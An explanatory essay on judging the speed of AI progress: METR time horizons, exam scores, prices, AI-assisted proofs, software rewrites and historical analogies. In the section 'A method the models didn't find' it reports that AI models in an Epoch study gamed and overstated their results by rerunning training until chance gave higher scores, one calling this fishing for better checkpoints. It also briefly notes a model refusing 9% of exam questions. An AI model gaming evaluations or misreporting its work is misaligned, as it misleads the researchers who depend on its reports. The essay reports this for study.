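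AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which reflect real jobs more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In October, then, the agents probably succeeded half the time on tasks around two or three hours long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that METR's November estimate of this length for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about a working week.

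Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at an 80% success rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated that AI could do tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's graph were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam says a gap of up to ten times was expected, because experts in a field work faster than the people METR timed. Messy work is a plausible reason for the remaining factor of three or four. Part of it may also come from the forecasts, since Naam compared the company data with an extrapolation from another index of AI capability, not with METR's own measurements.

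Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Several months of data from one company aren't enough to establish how fast AI is improving at real work, but it is an assumption that the slope of METR's graph measures this.

### Right half the time

The 50% success rate in the definition is easy to forget. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* pointed out. That is two minutes longer than GPT-5's 80% horizon, even though the 50% horizon doubled between the two models.

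The 80% figure has since risen. Naam puts it at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that METR added to the graph in May 2026. METR had changed its tasks and corrected its method in the meantime, so not all of the increase is progress.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all, which he considers the main problem with current AI. METR's author partly agrees, saying that some work isn't worth automating unless a model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

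A model's failures matter less when they are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes you two hours and a model gets it right half the time. If you can check the answer in five minutes and do the work yourself when it's wrong, you spend 65 minutes on average. If checking takes as long as doing the work, you spend three hours on average, an hour more than you would without the model.

METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% because it can't measure them with its tasks. It would need around 300 very different tasks at every length, almost none of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

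METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are alike. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, since METR calculates both numbers from the same fitted curve. Very reliable performance could improve more slowly without the graph showing it.

### How far to trust a single dot

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates it by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its own tasks and refitting the curve, which shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the set. The METR author says he has no idea whether the true figure is three and a half hours or six and a half. News reports that a model beat the previous record by 10% or 20% therefore mean very little.

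METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even less certain, at 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR also recalculated the estimate in several reasonable ways.

| How METR calculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after a correction in March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
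| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks impossible, because giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. This happens because models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. A steep curve can't fit those failures, so the fitting procedure produces a shallow one, which stays above 50% for longer. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours that could lower the far end of the curve.

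The slope of the line is much more reliable than the individual dots. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. If those times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. On a logarithmic graph, an error that changes every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 would shift any date read off the line by about eight months at the original rate, or four at the recent one.

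An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line. For example, METR might have recruited better people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has a related worry that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin's complaint that METR timed a small and biased sample of people matters most if the bias varies with task length, because a bias that is the same at every length would shift the dots without changing the slope.

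### Has the curve already turned?

Even a precisely measured trend can end. In February 2026, the researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data instead of an exponential curve and found that its turning point, after which growth slows, had already passed.

We can test this against measurements made since then. An ordinary S-curve is symmetrical, so it levels off at twice its height at the turning point. At the start of that February, the longest horizon on METR's graph was about six hours, for GPT-5.2. If an S-curve in hours had already passed its turning point by then, no model should ever get much beyond 12 hours.

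Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours within weeks, though its confidence interval was too wide to refute anything. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week on a new set of longer tasks, and horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. Those results are very hard to reconcile with a turning point before February.

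METR had already explained why it didn't trust such fits. An S-curve looks exponential at first, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different predictions of where it will level off. For the same reason, the data can't rule out a turning point in 2027. The S-curve's failure shows only that growth hadn't slowed by the date its authors calculated.

A forecast of a slowdown is more useful if it gives a cause. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because much of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers' software rewards its successes. Companies had been spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on this, and a share can't grow forever. METR's November figures showed no sign of that slowdown. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting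 a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster who had since joined METR looked back at predictions made in mid-January for the whole of 2026 and found, a month later, that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

### Running out of tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't. It is running short of tasks the best models can't do. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it noted on the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so people describe that model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. Marcus points out that there was still plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success.

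Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. In one of its other studies, METR assumes a rate of $150 an hour for skilled programmers. At that rate, paying one person to attempt a month-long task would cost about $25,000, and that person might fail.

In July 2026 METR proposed an additional measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which people and an AI working alone would make equal progress on a problem. The AI is better value than people only on smaller budgets. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000, so the best could match people only for an improvement of a little over 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR tested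 their programs again.

The measure counts partial progress, whereas a time horizon depends on passes and fails. It also includes the cost of the experiments, which made up 70–90% of the spending in most runs. But it covers only problems where progress can be measured by a number that people can check. It would also stop working if AI became better value than people at every budget, because there would be no crossing point to report.

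METR returned to time horizons in November with the longer tasks on which it tested GPT-6 Astra. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

The time horizon gets harder to interpret as it grows. Someone who works on a project for three years talks to colleagues, gets feedback from a manager and changes plans along the way. METR's tasks before the November update were all self-contained. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an AI can replace that person with the usual supervision, or that it can do the whole job with none. METR's author says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved working back and forth with a human.

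## What other evidence of speed can a non-specialist judge?

METR's graph takes a lot of explaining for something that looks so simple, and a sceptical reader may not want to rely on one small nonprofit. There is plenty of other evidence that AI is improving quickly, though much of it is hard for an outsider to judge. Four questions help:

1. Does it come in a unit people already use, such as dollars or days?
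2. Did someone run the same test at two dates?
3. Did anyone outside the company that built the model check the result?
4. Could a person with no training recognise a success?

The second question matters most for the claim that AI is improving fast. One impressive result shows how capable a model is, but measuring the speed of improvement requires two results and the time between them.

Very little evidence does well on all four. One rare example is a test of whether people can spot AI-generated images. US adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For models released since 2025, they managed only 54%, which is close to guessing. Anybody can understand this test and try a version of it at home. But it covers only pictures,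 and scores can't fall much further, because people who guess will still be right about half the time.

### An exam with a misleading name

Test scores are the most common evidence of speed. The exam most often in the news comes from the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Experts wrote its 2,500 questions on dozens of subjects because models were already getting more than 90% on older exams. The best model in the paper got 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

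Several other sources give scores from the months in between. *ReThinker* (2026) and *Watson & Holmes* (2026), two papers on AI reasoning, quote Grok 4's score and the top score on the exam's public leaderboard. A copy of Anthropic's own test notes, on a page also titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, covers Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

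| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Best model in the original paper | 8% |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | about 25% |
| Early 2026 | Top of the public leaderboard | about 38% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, tested by Anthropic | 56.8% without tools, 64.7% with |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, tested by Artificial Analysis | 53% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, tested by Anthropic | 74.2% with tools |

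The tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, explain only a little of the 66-point rise. They added about eight points to Mythos Preview's score.

The June result looks out of place because it is lower than Anthropic's April figure for an earlier model. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions, and the two testers used different set-ups, which can change scores a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in the official set-up and 38.3% in OpenAI's own, which let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the details). OpenAI's argument that a model should have a decent set-up is fair, but anyone comparing two scores needs to know that both came from the same set-up.

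The low starting score is also partly artificial, because the exam's makers tested candidate questions on the best models of the time and filtered them for difficulty.

Scores can also rise because of *contamination*, which means that a model has already seen the questions or answers. This can happen during training or, if the model can search the web, during the test. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another of its models check the transcripts for answers found online, and marked those answers wrong. Neither measure removes what a model learned in training, and the exam's makers have put it on a public website, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise in scores comes from memory.

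High scores bring the opposite problem, saturation, in which scores stop rising even if the models are still getting better. This can happen below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition test in which about 6% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous. A model that scored 94% might have nothing left to get right.

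AI models now quickly reach near-top scores on hard tests. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A few months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of that tier, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, ran those tests, but the revision makes the scores slightly less comparable.

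A non-specialist can reasonably conclude from the Humanity's Last Exam scores that models have become much better at hard questions with short answers. The rise from 8% to 74.2% doesn't mean they are nine times as clever. The name can also mislead, because a reader who hears that AI has nearly passed "humanity's last exam" may think there is nothing left to test. Its makers meant it to be the last exam of its type, with short answers that a computer can mark.

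### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Prices are easier to understand than exam marks. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or to about one-thirteenth of its starting level after a year. If car prices fell that fast, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later.

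Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, one of the "PhD-level" science tests. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall. At their average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. The example shows a faster fall because it covers the period just after models first reached the score, when prices drop about 75-fold a year. After two years, the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. The 13-fold figure is therefore the better one for a writer describing the general trend.

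Even that figure depends on the choice of tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year, for one mathematics contest, to a thousandfold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch's measurements start in 2023 and that Epoch extrapolated the figures for earlier years.

Prices do well on three of the four questions, because everyone knows what a dollar is, the test stays the same, and an outside group does the calculations. They do worse on recognition, because most people never buy answers to physics exam questions. One reader of the article commented that the price of finished work, including retries and a person to check the result, probably falls much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall is due to AI companies selling at a loss.

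People who pay for AI may also doubt that it is getting cheaper. Watkins (2026) explains in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* that old capabilities get cheaper while the newest ones stay expensive, so customers who keep moving to the latest model see their costs rise. Falling prices show that companies can provide the same capability for less, whereas the speed claim is about new capabilities. The two are related, because a cheap model can run for longer or in more copies, but a writer shouldn't offer one as proof of the other.

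### What a theorem can show

Few people can judge a proof, but anyone can follow what happened to a famous problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers, dates from 1859. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed but improved a related result (Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)). According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no nearer to a solution than a week before. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

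A layperson doesn't have to take Anthropic's word for the proof, because others have checked it. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, after running several independent checking programs (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). They also confirmed that the statement Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis, which matters because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass the other checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

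Specialists' surprise is also useful evidence. In October, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026)).

A layperson can't conclude that the AI solved the problem alone. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards promising approaches, although he says it far outpaced him near the end. For the same reason, August and November weren't quite the same test repeated. It also isn't certain that the problem was beyond unaided humans. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier.

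It is also too early to say what the proof is good for. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was "super excited" by the result but said that no human yet fully understands it.

It is hardest to judge what the theorem implies about AI's other abilities. Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company saying that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes that danger seriously, but suggests that models might instead solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Because a computer can check a proof but not a wedding plan, the theorem is strong evidence about models' mathematical ability but much weaker evidence about their other abilities.

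A non-specialist can best judge the speed of progress by how much AI has to achieve to make the news. In December 2025, solving one open problem was enough for a headline in The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. By May 2026, OpenAI had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and in October it released 706 results at once.

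Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The result means that one particular calculation on a grid of numbers has no efficient method using only addition and multiplication. A layperson can do very little with that statement, but the reaction of Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, is much easier to understand. With five weeks of the year left, he called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

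Lists of successes are more informative when they include the number of attempts, because readers can then estimate how the system would do on the next problem. In 2025 mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)).

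### Programs rewritten in days

People can judge an AI's speed on a large software project by comparing the days it took with the months or years they would expect a team to need. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

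GitHub used AI agents to rebuild a program in three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. Most readers don't know how long that should take, so they need a comparison from someone who does. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That helps, but it is one person's estimate, and no team did the same work without AI to check it against.

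Rewriting a program also suits AI unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, so the agents can keep comparing the two and fixing the differences, which they couldn't do if they were designing a new product.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 with an example that is easier for non-specialists to judge. An engineer gave the model an empty folder and asked for an operating system. More than 1,000 AI agents worked around the clock for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop, with windows and a login screen, which most people would recognise (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). But it was a prototype, the company picked the example, and the source code of several real operating systems is public, so the model had probably learned from them. There is also no earlier result to compare it with. Giving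 the same request to a model from 2025 would make the example much better evidence of speed.

### Points that nobody can picture

Researchers combine many tests into one index so that a trend can continue after any single test saturates. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, the group built one of these from several mathematics tests. It assumed that the chance p of a model answering a question correctly is

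p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has 88%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

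Epoch stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 130 and GPT-5 got 150, to match its main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It could have chosen 2 and 3 instead, so GPT-5 is not 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any useful sense. Shoe sizes are arbitrary too, but people know from wearing shoes roughly what one size up feels like, and no one has that kind of experience with 20 index points.

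Epoch tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: its main index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the following months' results. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among older ones.

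A single straight line best fitted the WeirdML results. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on training them for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The three measures that show progress speeding up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so they aren't independent evidence. Companies have worked hardest on these subjects because a computer can mark the answers automatically. The study supports saying that progress in mathematics and programming has sped up, but extending that to AI in general goes a bit too far.

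Even people who follow these indexes closely have trouble interpreting them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Mythos Preview was about on trend by outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data.

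Todd's favourite measure is revenue, because it is hard to fake. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue provides a kind of outside judgement, because customers decide whether the products are worth paying for. But it also partly reflects how widely AI is used, so it can grow when more firms start buying a product that hasn't changed.

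### A method the models didn't find

Some of the most useful evidence on the other side also comes from Epoch. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train an AI model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen it. Each AI had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars.

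GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both overstated their results in their reports. They had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better, but still couldn't match it.

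Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. In another study, agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions. R&D World reported that they had trouble recognising when an approach had failed and deciding which ideas deserved a week of computing.

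These results are good evidence against the idea that AI can already replace researchers. They are weak evidence about speed because each test was done at one date, and a single success would be weak evidence for the same reason. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and think that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have done. That is a judgment rather than a measurement, but they plan to repeat the test, and the second result will be more useful than the first because the two can be compared.

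### The model people happen to try

Many people judge AI by the examples they have seen, which depend on who chose them. A company launching a model shows the model's best results, while someone who thinks AI is overrated posts a screenshot of a chatbot miscounting coffee mugs. Both examples can be genuine, but neither shows how many attempts it took.

People's own experience can also mislead them. Claude Fable 5.2 comes only with paid plans, so a person who tries the free version of Claude is using a different model. Paying users don't have access to everything either, since Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 has an even more outdated impression, and may not realise that the product they tried no longer exists.

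Even a person who always uses the latest model may notice little change if they mostly ask for recipes and polite emails. Models were already good enough at these years ago, so such requests, like a saturated test, can no longer show improvement.

A reader can get a better impression of the speed by writing down ten questions from their own work or hobby, hard enough that today's models get some wrong and familiar enough that the reader can tell. They can keep the questions off the internet, ask the best model available to them each question several times, and record the model's name and every failure. In six months they can repeat the test with the best model then available. Ten questions are too few to detect a small change, but a rise from three right answers to eight would be hard to miss.

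## Do comparisons with pandemics, electricity and imagined futures inform or mislead?

Few readers will spend six months testing chatbots on questions about their hobby, so most learn how fast AI is improving from other people's comparisons. Popular writers have compared it to the first weeks of a pandemic and to the arrival of electric motors in factories, and one group of forecasters has written a story about the next few years.

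An analogy uses a case people know to describe one they don't. Suppose the last three restaurants at an address have failed, and a neighbour predicts the fourth will too. The neighbour is probably right if the first three failed because there is nowhere to park, since the fourth will have the same problem. But if they failed because the same bad cook owned all three, the address had nothing to do with it. Judging an analogy therefore requires knowing what caused the outcome in the familiar case and whether the new case shares that cause. Counting similarities doesn't help much, because any two things have many.

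### February 2020

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. On 10 February 2026 he posted an essay of about 5,000 words, *Something Big Is Happening*, on X. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reports that it had over 20 million views within a day, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. X's counts aren't always reliable, as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) points out, and some of those views must have come from people scrolling past.

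Shumer thinks AI is now in the phase where warnings still sound overblown, and opens by asking readers to think back to February 2020. The stock market was doing well, children were at school, and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too much time on strange websites. About three weeks later, offices had closed and the children were at home. A blogger who reposted this opening in *Matt* called it the post they had wanted to write.

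He addressed the essay to friends and family, and told CNBC his core message was that working people should start using AI and experimenting with it. A summary also titled *Something Big Is Happening* lists his evidence. He gives AI a plain-English description of a program he wants, leaves for hours, and returns to find it finished and better than he could have made it. He cites METR's doubling times and an OpenAI model that was "instrumental in creating itself". He also thinks most people are judging AI by what they tried in 2023 or 2024.

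The comparison with February 2020 works well for one of his conclusions, that most people are overlooking something that is already growing. They overlooked the virus because the numbers were still small, most of the cases were somewhere else, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Similarly, the early effects of AI have fallen heavily on programmers, and most readers aren't programmers. Even some critics who were unimpressed by his essay accept this part. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), a technology writer agrees that other professions will follow coding.

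The pandemic comparison does little to support the conclusion that everybody's life is about to be rearranged. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* makes the objection most clearly. The virus was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to get through markets, regulators, purchasing departments and liability rules. March 2020 was so sudden because the virus spread without anyone agreeing to it, but a company has to choose to adopt an accounting system. The hosts of the show TBPN likewise expected AI's effects to be gradual and to differ by industry, according to TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026).

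The objection is a little too strong. The virus spread regardless of institutions, but governments and employers closed the offices within days, so institutions can evidently move fast when the people running them are frightened enough. Changing how people work is still slower than closing their office, because it takes months of small decisions rather than one order. Consent is also less individual than it sounds, since a translator who never opens a chatbot can lose work to one because clients have agreed to use it.

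Ten months later, the part about not noticing looks more accurate than the part about daily life. AI systems have since helped to prove theorems that few people expected to see proved in their lifetimes, but AI has not changed daily life the way the pandemic did in March 2020.

In the last week of February 2020, officials with nothing to sell were warning the public about the pandemic, though readers may also come away thinking that only a few odd people online saw it coming. That week, Italy was locking down towns, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that "disruption to everyday life may be severe", and Canada's health minister advised people to stock up on food and medication.

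Shumer has a commercial interest in AI, though a less simple one than his critics sometimes imply. He gains if more people try AI tools. But TBPN's hosts noted that his own product adds search and citations to other companies' models, and those companies are building the same features themselves, so rapid progress could also put him out of business. His record is a bigger problem. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world, but outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores, and he apologised for getting ahead of himself.

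How much this matters depends on the claim. Readers can look up METR's doubling times, whoever quotes them, but they can't check what Shumer found on his screen when he came back to it. Pavón complains that nearly all of the evidence consists of personal accounts like this. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but thought that Shumer had removed the context. METR's figures are an obvious example, since they describe a 50% success rate on tasks that come mostly from software.

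Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, defends the essay as a good overview for the layperson, mainly because it is easy to digest, which he says Dario Amodei's latest essay was not. That is a fair defence of a piece meant for relatives, but it is weakened because the most digestible part, the pandemic comparison, is also the part most likely to give them the wrong timetable.

### Motors on old shafts

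People who expect slower change usually prefer to compare AI to electricity. In a factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned a shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor, and leather belts and smaller shafts carried the motion to rows of machines below. The shafts and belts ran from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

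Factories began using electric motors in about 1883. At first, most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and finally gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement known as unit drive.

Unit drive saved energy, but removing the shafts mattered more. Managers could put machines in the order the work required. Builders could make factories lighter and all on one floor, because the walls no longer had to support tons of turning metal. Workers could alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright (1999) measured the delay in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to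 the labour and capital that went into it, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Electrification shows how far the spread of a technology can lag behind its invention. The economist Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why productivity was growing disappointingly slowly while computers were improving rapidly. Some sceptics replied that electrification and computerisation have little in common, but *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* extends it to chatbots.

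How much of the electricity comparison carries over to AI depends on why factories took so long to electrify. David and Wright explain that the old plants still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable, and that electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917. They also attribute part of the productivity surge of the 1920s to the end of mass immigration from Europe. This had made industrial labour 50% to 70% more expensive relative to other prices, which changed whom firms hired and how long those workers stayed.

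Existing equipment doesn't hold back AI's users the way old plants held back electrification. An office can start using a chatbot on the computers it already owns, and it doesn't have to wait decades for a cheap supply. But many offices are adding AI to an old process, much as the mill in Taftville put a new motor on an old shaft. For example, a model may draft a report in a minute while three managers still take a week each to approve it.

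The electricity comparison therefore supports the general claim that a new technology pays off fully only when people reorganise work around it, but it doesn't support any particular number of years. A writer who says that electricity took 40 years, so AI will too, is using the length of the delay without considering its causes. The switch to electricity was also slow only in relative terms. Steam engines supplied around 80% of the power for machinery in 1900, and electric motors supplied about 78% in 1929. Devine calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete change in energy use.

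### What "normal" means

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general view of AI on this kind of history. They separate invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from three later stages. Innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is the decision to use them, and diffusion is the longer process in which organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

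When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they are describing AI today, predicting its near future and recommending that we treat it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They count electricity and the internet as normal too. Five months after first making this argument, they had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who had warmed to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood it, since it doesn't depend on models being bad.

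The label "normal technology" needs too much explaining to work well for the general public. A reader who sees only the title *AI as Normal Technology* will probably conclude that not much is going to happen. But *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the paper as predicting that something very like human-level AI will arrive gradually over a few decades and take over much of what people do. If that interpretation is right, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word.

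The view does help explain why AI can improve so fast while so little seems to change, which puzzles many people. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference include figures that are now old but still useful. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The second range is a quarter of the first, which is what you get if people are 25% more productive while using AI and no different for the rest of the week. By the same arithmetic, a model that doubled workers' output during those hours would add at most 3.5% to total output until people used it for more hours.

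A low productivity figure could mean that AI is less capable than its test scores imply, or that it is as capable but organisations haven't adapted to it yet. Both could be true in different jobs, and the figure can't be used to distinguish between them.

### Can AI speed its own spread?

The difference most likely to undermine the comparison with electricity is that an AI system might be able to redesign the workplace around it, which an electric motor couldn't do. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, produce training material for the staff, and answer their questions.

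*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts numbers on this disagreement. It defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure, including the companies' revenue growth. The post still describes diffusion as very hard, and says AI might not be clever enough to get past regulation.

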